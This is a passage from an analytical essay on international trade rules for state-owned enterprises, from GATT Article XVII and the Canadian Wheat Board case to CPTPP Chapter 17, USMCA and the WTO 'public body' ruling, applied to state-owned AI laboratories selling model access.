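Part of the reason may be that evidence is hard to get. Under the WTO protocol, any person, company or member government can ask an official enquiry point about trade measures that China has to publish, and should generally get a reply within 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases. A chipmaker could use this to find a published purchasing rule, but not to find out about an official's telephone call.

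### The Canadian Wheat Board

Meanwhile, the United States had chosen to test Article XVII against a different state trader, the Canadian Wheat Board, which sold the wheat grown in western Canada. American farmers had complained about the Board for years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the American allegations concerned the Board's trading practices, Canada's treatment of imported grain, and subsidies for exports to the United States. The United States opened domestic trade investigations and also took Canada to the WTO.

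Its WTO complaint focused on the privileges that Canada had given the Board:

- Only the Board could buy and sell western Canadian wheat for export or for people to eat in Canada.
- It could set the initial price that farmers received on delivery, subject to government approval.
- The government guaranteed those initial payments, the Board's own borrowing and some of its sales on credit to foreign buyers.

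The United States argued that these privileges let the Board undercut private grain traders. A private trader has to buy wheat at the market price and borrow at its own risk, whereas the Board had its supply secured by law and its debts backed by the government. According to the United States, the Board could even borrow cheaply under the guarantee and earn income by lending the money at a higher rate. The United States argued that these advantages let the Board lower prices in particular markets, and alleged that in some countries it was selling high-quality wheat at a discount to compete with cheaper, lower-quality wheat. The United States called this a "protein giveaway".

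The United States argued that the whole system of law, privileges and official inaction necessarily led to sales that broke Article XVII, rather than challenging any particular sale. It therefore did not have to prove what individual customers had paid, but it had the harder task of showing that the Board was bound to break the rules. Its first attempt at the claim failed in June 2003 because it had not adequately identified the Canadian laws it was challenging, and it had to file again.

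The panel rejected the export claim in its April 2004 report. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that the privileges gave the Board more freedom over prices than a commercial trader had, and that the Board could use this freedom to offer non-commercial terms. But it found nothing in the Board's legal structure, mandate or privileges that gave the Board an incentive to favour some markets for non-commercial reasons. Some evidence suggested that the Board charged different prices for the same quality of wheat in different countries, but for commercial reasons.

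The panel examined who controlled the Board to decide what it had an incentive to do. Farmers elected ten of its fifteen directors, and the government did not run its daily business. The United States objected on appeal that the government appointed the Board's president and could direct the Board to act as its agent. Canada replied that the United States had previously accused it of supervising the Board too little. Even a conduct rule can therefore lead to an inquiry into who controls a company when the complaint is about the company's incentives. Humain could not defend itself as the Board did, because its shareholders are a sovereign wealth fund and a state oil company.

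The panel also ruled that a government is responsible for a state trader's breach even if it did not intervene. So a government could not defend a discriminatory sale just by proving that its state-owned AI lab set the price on its own.

Canada did lose on its treatment of imported grain. The panel found that rules on letting foreign grain into Canadian grain elevators, rules on mixing it, and a revenue cap for railways broke national treatment. The USTR summary of the case lists these measures by section number. They were ordinary laws and regulations, and the panel could compare how they treated foreign and domestic grain without judging the Wheat Board's motives. Canada did not appeal these findings. The United States appealed its loss on exports, and the Appellate Body reported on 30 August 2004.

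### Discrimination comes first

The Appellate Body confirmed that the duty to follow commercial considerations depends on the duty not to discriminate. It relied mainly on the wording of Article XVII, in which the non-discrimination clause "shall be understood to require" commercial buying and selling. The judges concluded that this phrase clarifies the scope of the non-discrimination duty rather than creating a separate one.

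The judges found support elsewhere in Article XVII. The official note on charging different prices in different markets addresses a difference in treatment together with its business justification. Another paragraph calls for further negotiations to reduce the obstacles that state traders create. The United States had cited that paragraph to show how serious the obstacles were, but the judges thought it also showed that the negotiators knew the article would not deal with all of them.

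The judges doubted that the Korean beef panel had meant anything different, since it had quoted the 1984 ruling with apparent approval. That was a charitable reading, because the panel's sentence fairly clearly suggested the opposite. After 2004, a complainant had to identify some difference in treatment before a panel could test whether the reasons for it were commercial. The importer that drew lots would be safe unless the lottery put one country at a disadvantage.

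The wheat ruling did not settle which kinds of discrimination are forbidden to state traders. The panel had agreed that a state seller may not discriminate between export markets. It only assumed that the ban also covers favouring the home market over export markets, and the Appellate Body did not decide whether it does. The Appellate Body also declined to say whether state traders owe national treatment, noting only that opinions differed.

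### Commercial behaviour without a level playing field

The United States wanted state traders to behave as "commercial actors", limited by the costs that private firms face. It argued that a state trader should at least charge enough to replace the goods it sold, because otherwise it could use its privileges to take market share from companies without them.

The Appellate Body rejected the American interpretation. It agreed with the panel that commercial considerations are those that matter in buying and selling as a business. A state trader should seek terms that economically benefit itself or its owners, members or beneficiaries, but it may use its privileges to get them, just as a private company uses its own advantages. The judges wrote that the American interpretation would require state traders to be "virtuous" commercial actors by not using their privileges.

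Canada gave the example of a large company with plenty of assets that might sell on credit to a customer whom a small company would ask for cash, with both acting sensibly. The state trader is in the large company's position, even if its strength comes from a government guarantee. A panel has to examine the particular market and cannot condemn a sale just because no private competitor could have matched its terms.

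The rule prohibits more than political favours. The panel had written that the rule was meant to stop state traders from acting as "political" actors, and the United States attacked that phrase. The Appellate Body pointed to a footnote in which the panel had explained that political motives were only one kind of non-commercial motive. A laboratory that gave one country a discount because its director had studied there would also have a non-commercial motive.

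The test is harder to apply when the owner is a state that hopes to build up an industry. Suppose a state laboratory offers another country cheap access in exchange for a promise to send engineers to train in the laboratory's home country. The ministry that owns the laboratory may expect an economic benefit, but a private shareholder would probably never see that benefit in the accounts. The Wheat Board case did not raise this problem because the panel saw the Board as serving its farmers, who want a good price for their wheat.

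China intervened as a third party on this issue, less than three years after making its own promises. It argued that gaining market share is a commercial aim and that ordinary companies sometimes sell below replacement value, for instance to clear stock or enter a new market. Both points are true of private business, and software companies often set low prices to attract their first customers. But a state developer could use the same arguments to explain its low prices, and an outsider would find that explanation difficult to disprove.

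The judges also kept the rule narrow because they saw no basis for turning Article XVII into a competition law for state companies. They noted that WTO agreements on subsidies, dumping and agriculture already dealt with other harmful conduct.

### Customers are protected, competitors are not

The parties also disagreed about whom the clause on adequate opportunity to compete protects. The United States read the word "enterprises" to include American grain companies trying to sell wheat in the same markets as the Board. The European Communities partly agreed, accepting that the Board could use its privileges but thinking that protecting rival sellers would provide a counterweight.

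The Appellate Body held that when a state trader is selling, the clause protects only those who want to buy from it. If an American company replaced the Board as the seller, the sale would no longer be the Board's, so the opportunity must be a chance to trade with the Board.

By the same logic, a state company that is buying should owe that opportunity to those who want to sell to it, which would protect foreign chipmakers seeking China Telecom's business. But the panel expressly did not decide this, because the case was only about a seller. It also recognised that one enterprise might be both a buyer and a seller. This could matter in AI, where a developer may rent computing power from a company whose models compete with its own. If a state laboratory charged that developer more than other customers because of its nationality, the developer could object as a customer even though it was also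 a rival.

### An example: model access below cost

The effect of these holdings is easiest to see with invented numbers. The example also assumes that Article XVII's duties extend to model access.

A state laboratory spends $4 to supply a million tokens, including a share of its training costs, and charges $1 for them in every country. It sells 20 trillion tokens a year and loses $60 million, which its government pays. A private developer abroad can supply a comparable model for $3 per million tokens and charges $3.30. The private developer is more efficient, but its customers leave for the state laboratory.

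The private developer persuades its government to bring a complaint. The panel would first look for a difference in how the laboratory treats its customers, and there is none, so the claim should fail at once. Getting past that step would not help the developer much. The laboratory could say that it was building market share and was entitled to use the advantage of state money. This argument would weaken if the laboratory lost money for years with no plan to recover it, since the terms are supposed to benefit the seller economically. But the developer could not claim an opportunity to compete for the laboratory's sales, because it does not want to buy anything.

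If the laboratory charges a hospital in Nairobi $2 and a comparable hospital in Lisbon $1, Kenya can point to the difference in treatment, and the laboratory must then give a commercial reason for it. If the laboratory's emails show that the foreign ministry wanted to reward Portugal for a diplomatic favour, Kenya should win.

Kenya could win even though its hospital pays only half of what the service costs. The private developer, which lost its business to a price it could not match, has no claim.

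The Appellate Body would refer the developer to the rules on subsidies and dumping. That is reasonable for servers or chips, but those agreements cover goods, and model access is probably a service. The WTO's services agreement commits governments to negotiate about subsidies but does not set equivalent limits on them. The developer could therefore lose under Article XVII because other rules deal with subsidies, and then find that those rules do not apply to what it sells.

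### Whether China promised more than Article XVII requires

If the state laboratory were Chinese, its rival's government could also bring a claim under paragraph 46, in which China promised that its state companies would buy and sell solely on commercial considerations. That paragraph lacks the words that made the commercial test depend on discrimination in the wheat case. A complainant could therefore argue that it imposes a separate duty, which a laboratory might break by selling to everyone at a loss that made no commercial sense.

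China could reasonably reply that it had accepted only the duty that every member has, because paragraph 45, just before the promise, refers to commercial considerations "as provided in the WTO Agreement". Even if the complainant won this argument, the wheat ruling's meaning of "commercial" would probably still apply, and under that meaning the laboratory may use its advantages and pursue market share.

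The complainant would have a better argument under the promise not to influence decisions. If a ministry had told the laboratory to charge $1, the complainant could challenge the instruction even if the price was a plausible business choice. China might answer that the promise allows influence "in a manner consistent with the WTO Agreement" and that no WTO rule forbids telling a company to sell a service cheaply to everyone. If a panel accepted that answer, the promise would add little to China's existing duties.

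Scholars disagree about how much these rules can achieve. Arora (2025), in *WTO Rules on State-Owned Enterprises Revisited*, argues that the WTO's existing approach is better than stricter rules aimed specifically at state companies, because it addresses harmful trade effects while leaving each country free to decide how much of its economy the state should own. She thinks China's extra promises give other members enough room to deal with Chinese state companies. Du reports a growing view that the current rules are neither coherent nor effective against China's form of state capitalism, partly because their drafters did not anticipate it.

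The wording of paragraph 46 is broad enough to support Arora's case, but its most useful parts depend on readings that no panel appears to have confirmed. A government relying on those parts would also need evidence of instructions that Chinese officials have no reason to write down.

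## 2003 to 2020: trade agreements strengthen the duty and add rules on state support

A private developer that loses customers to a state laboratory's subsidised price has no claim under Article XVII as the Appellate Body read it in the wheat case. Governments that wanted stricter rules wrote them into trade agreements among smaller groups of countries. Some of these agreements required state companies to act commercially as a separate duty, which a company could break without discriminating against anyone. Later ones also limited the financial support a government could give its companies.

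### Singapore's promises to the United States

An early example is the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore, which predates the wheat ruling by more than a year. The two countries signed it on 6 May 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Singapore Free Trade Agreement* (2003). Singapore's government had large stakes in many of the country's leading businesses, known there as government-linked companies, and held many of these stakes through Temasek, a state holding company.

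Singapore promised that such companies would buy and sell goods and services "solely in accordance with commercial considerations" and would not discriminate against American goods, service suppliers or investments. The agreement makes these separate promises, so the United States could challenge an uncommercial sale without first showing discrimination.

The agreement also defines non-discriminatory treatment as the better of national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. This settled a question for Singapore that Article XVII leaves open, by barring government-linked companies from preferring a supplier because it was local. These are all conduct rules, and because they cover services, they would also apply to paid access to an AI model.

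The agreement covers any Singaporean company over which the government has "effective influence", through either a majority of the votes or substantial influence over the board or management. If the government and its companies hold more than 20 percent of the votes and form the largest block, the agreement presumes effective influence unless Singapore can show otherwise. An annex gives the example of a government that owns all of a holding company, which owns 25 percent of Company A, which owns 75 percent of Company C. Companies A and C both count as government enterprises by presumption, although the government's economic share of Company C is only about 19 percent.

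Singapore also agreed to keep reducing its shareholdings, with the goal of "substantially eliminating" those that gave it effective influence. It could still vote its shares, but it agreed not to direct its companies' decisions except in ways consistent with the agreement. The promise to sell was hard to enforce because it had no deadline and allowed for the state of the capital markets. Two decades later, Temasek was still the majority shareholder of Singapore Airlines. A government determined to control its own AI developer might sign such a loose promise, but the promise would do little for the developer's competitors.

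The agreement also required a yearly public report on government-linked companies with more than 50 million Singapore dollars in revenue or assets. The report had to give the state's shares and votes, any special voting rights, and the names of officials on each board. It did not have to include prices or contracts, and Temasek itself was exempt.

The two countries' obligations were unequal. American government enterprises only had to avoid discrimination when selling to Singaporean investors' businesses in the United States. They had no matching duty to buy and sell commercially.

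### The 2008 bargain on sovereign funds

By 2008 the United States was also negotiating over how foreign governments invested. On 20 March officials from the United States, Abu Dhabi and Singapore met in Washington and agreed on a short set of principles for sovereign wealth funds and the countries that receive their money. Sovereign wealth funds are state-owned funds that buy assets abroad, often with money from commodity exports or foreign exchange reserves.

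Under the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Joint Release of Policy Principles for Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2008), funds were to invest solely on commercial grounds, not to advance their governments' geopolitical goals, and to write this into their investment policies. They were also to maintain strong governance and internal controls, disclose more about their finances and compete fairly with private investors. In return, host countries were to avoid protectionist barriers, treat similar investors equally and keep any security restriction proportional to a genuine risk from the transaction.

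This deal was more balanced than the 2003 agreement because both the owner of the money and the country receiving it accepted limits. A similar deal might suit AI, with a government promising commercial conduct by its developer in exchange for predictable access to foreign chips or customers.

But the principles were voluntary. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Reaches Agreement on Principles for Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* (2008) presents them as a contribution to work at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. That work led in October 2008 to the Santiago Principles, a longer code drawn up by an international group of funds. The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Release Of The Generally Accepted Principles And Practices For Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2008) confirms that this code was voluntary too. A fund that bought an AI laboratory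 to secure its government's supply of models would go against the spirit of both texts, but nobody could take it to a tribunal. The March principles also cover only how a fund invests, not how the companies it owns treat their customers.

### Chapter 17 of the trans-Pacific agreement

The most detailed rules came from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 12 countries signed in 2016. The United States withdrew the next year, and the other 11 brought most of the text into force at the end of 2018 as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). They suspended some provisions that the United States had wanted, but Matsushita and Lim find in *Taming Leviathan as Merchant* that this did not substantially affect Chapter 17, which covers state-owned enterprises.

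Chapter 17 of the TPP expressly lets a member set up and keep state-owned companies, so it has no equivalent of Singapore's promise to sell. It still mixes conduct rules with structural rules. The text is in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*.

| Provision | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and sales | Follow commercial considerations and do not discriminate | Conduct |
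| Delegated powers | Respect the treaty when using government authority | Conduct |
| Civil claims | Let courts hear claims over a foreign state company's local business | Conduct |
| State support | Do not harm other members through favourable finance | Structural |
| Disclosure | Reveal ownership and support when another member asks | Neither: it supplies evidence for both |
| Regulators | Treat state and private companies impartially | Neither: it binds the regulator |
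| Singapore's annex | Keep the owner out of company decisions | Structural |

The rule on state support is structural because it limits how a government finances its company. But it applies only when the support harms another member, so a government could comply by raising the company's export prices while keeping the support.

### Which companies the chapter covers

Chapter 17 defines a state-owned enterprise as a company that is principally engaged in commercial activities and in which the government directly owns more than 50 percent of the share capital, controls more than 50 percent of the votes through ownership interests, or can appoint a majority of the board. The word "directly" appears only in the share capital test, so a government that holds a developer through a fund might fail that test but pass the voting test.

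These tests are easier to apply than Singapore's "effective influence", but they miss more companies that a government can influence. A company would fall outside the chapter if the government held 49 percent of its shares and votes and had the right to name two of its five directors, even if every other shareholder held less than 1 percent.

The commercial part of the definition creates a different gap. A company's activities count as commercial if it aims at profit and decides its own quantities and prices. Ma notes in *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP* that work done on a not-for-profit basis, or only to recover costs, falls outside this definition. A state institute that gave away its model weights would probably not be covered. A laboratory whose ministry fixed all its prices could also argue that its activities were not commercial, so very tight state control might weaken the case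 for applying the rules.

The agreement also exempts a company from the main duties if the company's commercial revenue fell below 200 million Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit based on major currencies) in any one of the previous three financial years. This threshold was somewhat under $300 million when the agreement took effect, and members adjust it for inflation every three years.

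This rule can keep a fast-growing AI developer exempt even after it has become large. Suppose a laboratory earns 50 million units in its first year, 300 million in its second, 900 million in its third and 2 billion in its fourth. It remains exempt throughout the fourth year because its first-year revenue still counts. The duties apply only from the fifth year, when it may already have taken most of the market. Because the test is based on revenue, a government could also spend billions on a laboratory with few paying customers and keep it exempt.

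### A separate duty to behave commercially

Members must ensure that their state companies act on commercial considerations when they buy or sell goods or services in the course of commercial activities. The chapter states this duty separately from non-discrimination, so a state importer that chose its foreign suppliers by lot could breach it, even though the wheat ruling would have allowed that.

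The non-discrimination duty fills the other gap in Article XVII by including national treatment. A state developer in one member country could not reject another member's chip in favour of a comparable domestic one merely because of its origin. When selling access to its model, it could not charge startups from another member more than similar domestic startups because of their nationality.

A state-owned enterprise may still charge different prices, or refuse to deal at all, for commercial reasons, which the text defines as those a privately owned company in the same business would normally consider. A state developer that withheld a dangerous capability from unvetted customers could point to private developers that do the same. The argument would be weaker if it vetted foreign customers but not companies from its own country.

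The definition does not make clear whether a state company may use the advantages its government gives it, which was the most important question in the wheat case. One reading is that a price only state money can sustain is uncommercial, because a private developer in the same market would have no treasury to pay its losses. The other is that such a price can be commercial, because any private company uses whatever advantages it has. *Is It Possible to Use State-Owned Enterprises*, an article on this duty, concludes that the wording can be read either to allow or to forbid governments to run companies to promote industrial and technological development. This uncertainty is serious for state AI laboratories, which usually exist to promote such development.

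American negotiators later tried to limit which private companies a state company could be compared with. A model text from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) compares the state company with a private one operating under "market-oriented conditions". Under that wording, a state laboratory could not justify its prices by pointing to a private rival that also depended on government money.

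A government may also give a state company a public service mandate at home. For instance, it could order its laboratory to offer schools a cheap tutoring model, even if no business would choose that price. The laboratory would still have to treat foreign-owned schools in the country no less favorably than domestic ones.

A separate rule requires each member to let its courts hear civil claims against another government's company over commercial activity on its own territory, if they would hear similar claims against private companies. A hospital could therefore sue at home if a foreign state-owned supplier cut off its access to a model in breach of contract, without persuading its own government to open a trade dispute. The rule covers ordinary civil claims and does not give the hospital a right to enforce Chapter 17.

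### When state support breaks the rules

Under Chapter 17, non-commercial assistance covers grants, debt forgiveness, loans or guarantees on better-than-market terms, and equity investments that depart from private investors' usual practice. It also covers goods and services supplied on favourable terms, except general infrastructure. Free computing time on a government cluster could qualify.

A complainant would also have to show that the company received the support because the state owned or controlled it. Support meets this test if the government reserves it for state companies, if those companies use most of it or get a disproportionate share, or if officials use their discretion to favour them. A computing programme that supported every domestic laboratory equally might be allowed, although it would hurt foreign competitors just as much.

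Government share purchases would be particularly difficult to judge in AI. The text compares a government's investment with private practice, "including for the provision of risk capital". Private investors have put large sums into AI developers that expect to lose money for years. A government could argue, perhaps correctly, that buying shares in a loss-making laboratory was the same sort of investment. The complainant would have to examine the share price, the forecasts used to set it and whether any private investor had accepted similar terms.

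Chapter 17 covers support that a state company receives from the government or from another state company. Ma calls this a "dual-role doctrine", because a state company can be both a receiver and a giver. Under WTO subsidy rules, a complainant challenging a state bank's cheap loan must first show that the bank has governmental authority. Chapter 17 drops that requirement, so a member harmed by a state bank's cheap loan to a state laboratory doesn't have to show that the bank was acting as an arm of government.

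A footnote in the copy published by the Brunei Ministry of Finance and Economy says that some transactions within a corporate group, such as those between a parent and its subsidiaries, do not count as non-commercial assistance. A state telephone company might use this exception to fund its AI subsidiary from telephone profits. That would weaken the rule, since several state AI developers belong to larger groups.

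Support breaks the rules only if it has "adverse effects" on another member, mainly by displacing that member's products or by significantly undercutting or depressing prices. To prove displacement, a complainant must normally show a shift in market shares over at least a year, by which time many models are obsolete. A claim of price undercutting has no such minimum period and would probably work better for disputes over model access.

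The state laboratory in the earlier example charges $1 for a million tokens that cost it $4, while its private rival charges $3.30. It sells 20 trillion tokens a year, so its revenue is only $20 million, which is far below the size threshold, and the rival's government has no case. If it sold 400 trillion tokens a year, its revenue would be $400 million and it would need $1.2 billion a year from its government. After three years of such sales, the rival's government could compare the two prices in another member's market and claim significant undercutting. The rival's government would have to prove that the laboratory received the money because of state ownership and that the money caused the low price, but it would not have to show that the laboratory discriminated between customers.

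For services, the chapter's rules on state support depend on where the customers are. They cover harm in other members' markets, but not services that a state company supplies at home or sells in countries that have not joined. If the laboratory and its rival were competing for hospital customers in Kenya, which is not a member, the rival's government would have no claim about state support. Members promised to negotiate on that gap within five years. A later British treaty covers some of the harm that state companies cause in third countries.

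Another exception covers the capital a government provides when it sets up a company. If the company mainly supplies services within its own country, the chapter treats that initial capital as harmless to competitors when the company also sells across borders. A government could therefore give a new laboratory several years' worth of training costs on its first day, and would have a strong incentive to make that first payment large.

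### What a government has to disclose

Each member must publish a list of its state-owned enterprises, or send it to the other members, and update it every year. Another member can ask about a particular company if it explains how that company may be affecting trade or investment. The reply must include the state's combined shares and votes, special voting rights, any officials on the board, and three years of revenue and assets.

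A member can also ask about support programmes. For a loan, the government must give the amount, the interest rate and the fees. For equity, it must give the sum invested, the shares received and any assessment it made before investing. These details go well beyond the mark-up figures that GATT members could request but rarely did. But the governments may keep the answers confidential between themselves, so a competitor may never see them.

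These articles do not require a developer to publish the terms on which it offers access. Another government could learn the interest rate on a state laboratory's debt without learning what the laboratory charges a foreign hospital for access.

Prices might be disclosed if a dispute reached a panel. The complaining government can send written questions within 15 days of the panel's establishment, and the other side has 30 days to answer. A second round follows. If a government does not cooperate, the panel "should draw adverse inferences", meaning that it should assume the missing evidence would have hurt that government's case. The panel also may not ask later for information that would help the uncooperative government. This is the most practical answer to missing evidence in the agreements discussed so far.

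### Exclusions for funds, procurement and named companies

Sovereign wealth funds are largely exempt from the treaty's binding rules if they serve solely as investment vehicles and have either joined the funds' international forum or endorsed the voluntary Santiago Principles. The text expressly extends much of the exemption for pension funds to the companies they own, but it doesn't do the same for sovereign funds. A laboratory owned by a sovereign fund therefore seems to remain covered by the treaty's rules. The rules on state support also apply to money passing through the fund.

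Government procurement is exempt as well. A state company may also supply goods or services exclusively to its own government for governmental functions. A laboratory that built a model only for the tax authority would therefore face few constraints under the chapter. If it also sold the model to foreign banks, those sales could fall within the rules, although training costs would be hard to divide between the two uses.

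Members also listed activities of particular state companies that would be exempt from the duties on trade and support. The *Chapter Summary* from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, explains that the lists give the company and the activity where possible. The exemptions apply to the companies a government has named, whether or not their shares trade on a stock exchange.

Companies owned by provinces, states and cities are exempt from many of the chapter's duties in ten of the original signatories, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Viet Nam. For example, the chapter would not require a laboratory owned by a Vietnamese city to trade commercially or without discrimination. AI developers often have regional owners, so this exclusion could matter more than the one for sovereign funds.

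Singapore obtained an exemption that reverses its 2003 promises. Companies owned by its sovereign funds do not have to meet the duties on purchases and sales. In return, the government and the funds may direct those companies' decisions only in ways consistent with the chapter. A further exemption covers non-commercial assistance that a company gives to another state company, but only if the state has stayed out of management. Singapore loses this exemption if the state or a fund appointed the chief executive or a majority of the board during the previous five years.

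The arrangement lets a government choose between regulating a company's conduct and staying out of the company's decisions. The second option could suit an AI developer owned by a passive fund, but it would be no use to a government that owns a developer in order to steer it.

### Control with less than half the shares

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in July 2020, kept the basic model and widened its coverage. It counts indirect as well as direct share ownership. It also adds a fourth test: whether a government has the power to control a company through any other ownership interest, "including indirect or minority ownership" (text published by Global Affairs Canada). The rules could therefore cover a developer in which a government holds 35 percent, if that stake lets the government control the company.

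To keep the indirect test from reaching too far down a chain of companies, the drafters included a footnote requiring state enterprises to own or control the next company at every level (International Trade Administration, 2023). A small stake held by a state company several steps away would not be enough.

The minority test still depends on ownership, so it would not apply if the state held no shares in a laboratory but officials controlled it through a licence, a procurement contract or a telephone call. To address such pressure, the American model text lists government interference in private companies' commercial decisions as a non-market practice, according to USTR.

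The European Union and China went further in the published draft of their Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, which they concluded in principle in December 2020. The "covered entities" it would regulate included majority state-owned companies, companies a government controlled through a minority stake, and companies whose actions a government had the legal power to direct. The last group could have included a private developer with no state shareholder, although informal government guidance might not have counted as a legal power.

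Covered entities would have had to buy and sell based on commercial considerations and not discriminate against the other side's investors. Either side could have requested information to check compliance. For subsidies to services, the draft provided only for transparency and consultation. The European Parliament froze its consideration of the deal in May 2021, after China imposed sanctions on some of its members, and neither side has ratified it.

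### The dispute over ownership

Arora defends the WTO's existing rules and calls their approach ownership neutrality, because the same duties apply to public and private companies. She contrasts it with the CPTPP's competitive neutrality, which aims to remove the advantages of state ownership. She worries that the CPTPP's approach would constrain governments that use state companies to correct market failures or build technical skills.

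She would improve the WTO's subsidy rules by giving panels a list of signs that a company exercises governmental authority. This would keep panels focused on what a company does for the government. They would no longer treat an arm's-length state laboratory and a heavily directed one alike just because the state owned 51 percent of each.

Supporters of rules based on ownership say that this kind of inquiry lets too many companies escape. The trade scholar David Gantz, quoted in Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*, prefers "bright-line rules" on shares, votes and board appointments. He argues that the WTO's test has excluded state companies that governments effectively control and heavily subsidise. He has a good point about majority ownership, which anyone can check in a share register. But the USMCA's minority test, which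 he also lists, is much less clear, because someone still has to decide whether a 35 percent shareholder controls the company.

They also argue that conduct rules alone cannot correct an advantage a company gets from its owner, so governments must disclose and limit their support. Global Affairs Canada's *State-owned enterprises and designated monopolies chapter summary* explains that financial and regulatory favours can distort trade when state companies compete with private ones. Trade analysts at the Cato Institute, which advocates free trade, gave the original trans-Pacific chapter 6 out of 10, calling its rules good but not ambitious enough.

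Arora's case is strong for chips and servers, which WTO subsidy rules already cover. It is weaker for model access, because the WTO's services agreement has no limit on subsidies that applies regardless of ownership and that she could propose strengthening. She also omits transparency, the part of Chapter 17 that private competitors most need. A different design could still meet her objection to treating state ownership as suspicious by applying rules on disclosure and harmful support to both public and private AI developers.

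Zhou (2021), in *Rethinking the (CP)TPP As A Model for Regulation of Chinese State-Owned Enterprises*, argues that the CPTPP rules are narrower than the promises China made when it joined the WTO and contain more exceptions. The texts support him on coverage. China's promise about commercial behaviour has no minimum stake, no revenue threshold and no general exclusion for provincial companies. It would therefore cover many Chinese developers that Chapter 17 would not.

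He finds that later American and European agreements mostly follow the CPTPP, and that they go beyond China's existing obligations only in their rules on subsidies for services and their bans on some additional subsidies. The rules on services may matter little to a steelmaker but could be decisive for an AI developer that sells access over the internet.

Zhou still sees some merit in the CPTPP model. Because governments can negotiate exceptions, they may be willing to accept gradually tighter rules that apply to everyone. He acknowledges that China would face weaker discipline if general rules replaced the ones written specifically for it. A government choosing between these approaches for AI would have to decide whether it cared more about holding China to broad but untested promises or about also binding other states that own AI developers.

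### China's application

China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, and China had still not joined when Ma wrote in 2026. Ma therefore treated Chapter 17 as a benchmark for reform rather than as law binding China. Even if China joined, a dispute over its AI laboratories would depend on the exceptions it had negotiated.

Chinese writers had begun to debate the terms before China applied to join the CPTPP. Zhang (2020), a former World Bank specialist in private sector development, argued in *If China Is to Join the CPTPP* that the rules on state companies would not be an obstacle. The chapter partly supports that view, since it lets governments keep their companies and allows many exceptions. Jiang and Zhou, in *A Review on CPTPP Rules of State-owned Enterprises and the Chinese Response*, described the chapter more sternly as a set of "three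 prohibitions", beginning with a ban on using subsidies to affect trade between members.

Ma's article describes changes China has since made at home. In July 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed 77 measures for extending reforms tested in free trade zones to the rest of the country. Four concern state companies. One calls for officials to act more like shareholders and less like administrators, and another calls for designated monopolies to buy and sell based on commercial considerations. The other two cover compensation for public services and fuller disclosure.

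Ma connects these measures to three parts of Chapter 17: the definition of a state company, commercial conduct and transparency. Ma does not connect them to the fourth part, the limit on state support. China separately reviews whether government policies distort competition, but this review covers only subsidies from government authorities, not those that state companies give one another, and it does not examine effects in foreign markets. A cheap loan from a state bank to a laboratory selling models abroad would fall outside the review for both reasons.

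China has therefore moved furthest on the parts that least affect its control of state companies. Ma also describes reform as upholding and strengthening the Communist Party's leadership over them. Chapter 17's duty on purchases and sales would allow such leadership if the companies still behaved commercially. Singapore's exemption would be much harder for China to use, because it requires the owner to stay out of company decisions.

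For foreign sales and investments, Ma proposes that Chinese authorities check whether cross-border support might conflict with trade agreements. State companies and banks would have to report the support they gave and received. Reviewers could ask for more information if a company had received, for example, more than 400 million yuan over three years. They would normally have 60 days to finish and could recommend changing or ending the support. The Chinese government would control the review, and Ma's proposal would give a foreign developer complaining about a subsidised rival no right to take part or see the result.

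## 2011 to 2025: importing governments turn to their own laws

A government that does not trust another country to review that country's subsidies can act at its own border. WTO rules have always let an importing country charge a countervailing duty, for example, which is an extra tariff that offsets a subsidy, if the subsidised imports injure a domestic industry. But the importing country must show that the support came from a government or a "public body", an entity whose acts count as the government's own. When the support is cheap steel from a state company or a cheap loan from a state bank, the case depends on what "public body" means.

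### When a state company counts as the government

The US Commerce Department had imposed countervailing duties on Chinese steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks. The manufacturers had bought steel, rubber and petrochemicals from state companies, and the department treated those suppliers as public bodies because the Chinese government held most of their shares. China complained to the WTO, where the panel sided with the United States, reading "public body" to mean any government-controlled entity.

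The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in a report published on 11 March 2011. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. If no statute expressly grants that authority, an investigator has to examine what the company does and how it relates to the government. Evidence that the government meaningfully controls the company can help show that it has governmental authority, but a majority shareholding alone does not prove such control.

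The Commerce Department had sometimes used a broader test that covered state ownership, officials on the board, control over the company's activities, pursuit of government policy and whether a statute had created the company. In these investigations it had asked only about ownership, and the judges found that it had failed in its duty to seek relevant information.

The Appellate Body did, however, agree with the United States that the Chinese state banks that had lent to the tyre makers were public bodies. The Commerce Department had relied on a Chinese law that required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies", and on evidence that the government appointed the banks' chief executives. A complainant can therefore win by pointing to a law or a settled practice that makes a state company carry out government policy.

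The judges did not treat government control as enough to make a company a public body, partly because the subsidy agreement has a separate provision for private bodies that a government entrusts or directs to give support. If every controlled company were a public body, investigators would seldom need to prove that the government had instructed a company to give support. The United States had warned that governments could give such instructions in secret. The judges replied that they could not interpret a treaty on the assumption that its members would evade it.

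If China Telecom rented computing power at a discount to a Chinese robot maker that exported its robots, an importing country could not count the discount as government support just because the state controls China Telecom. Even Humain would not be a public body solely because all its shareholders are state shareholders.

Critics of the ruling argued that the ordinary meaning of "public body" includes a company the state controls, and that nothing in the agreement excludes such a company. A critique published by WITA, a Washington trade association, objected that the narrow reading favours "non-market economies operating through SOEs" (state-owned enterprises). In a 2019 case, the Appellate Body eased the burden slightly by confirming that an investigator need not connect each transaction to a government function. Once the investigator shows that a company is a public body, the company's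 relevant conduct counts as the state's.

### Influence without shares

Wu (2016) argued in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* that the difficulty went beyond one phrase. The negotiators who admitted China to the WTO in 2001 had not anticipated the economy it would build. A state agency holds the largest industrial companies, the government controls the main banks, and planning officials and regulators influence investment. The Communist Party, which Wu treats as a separate political actor from the state, also takes an active part in managing state companies.

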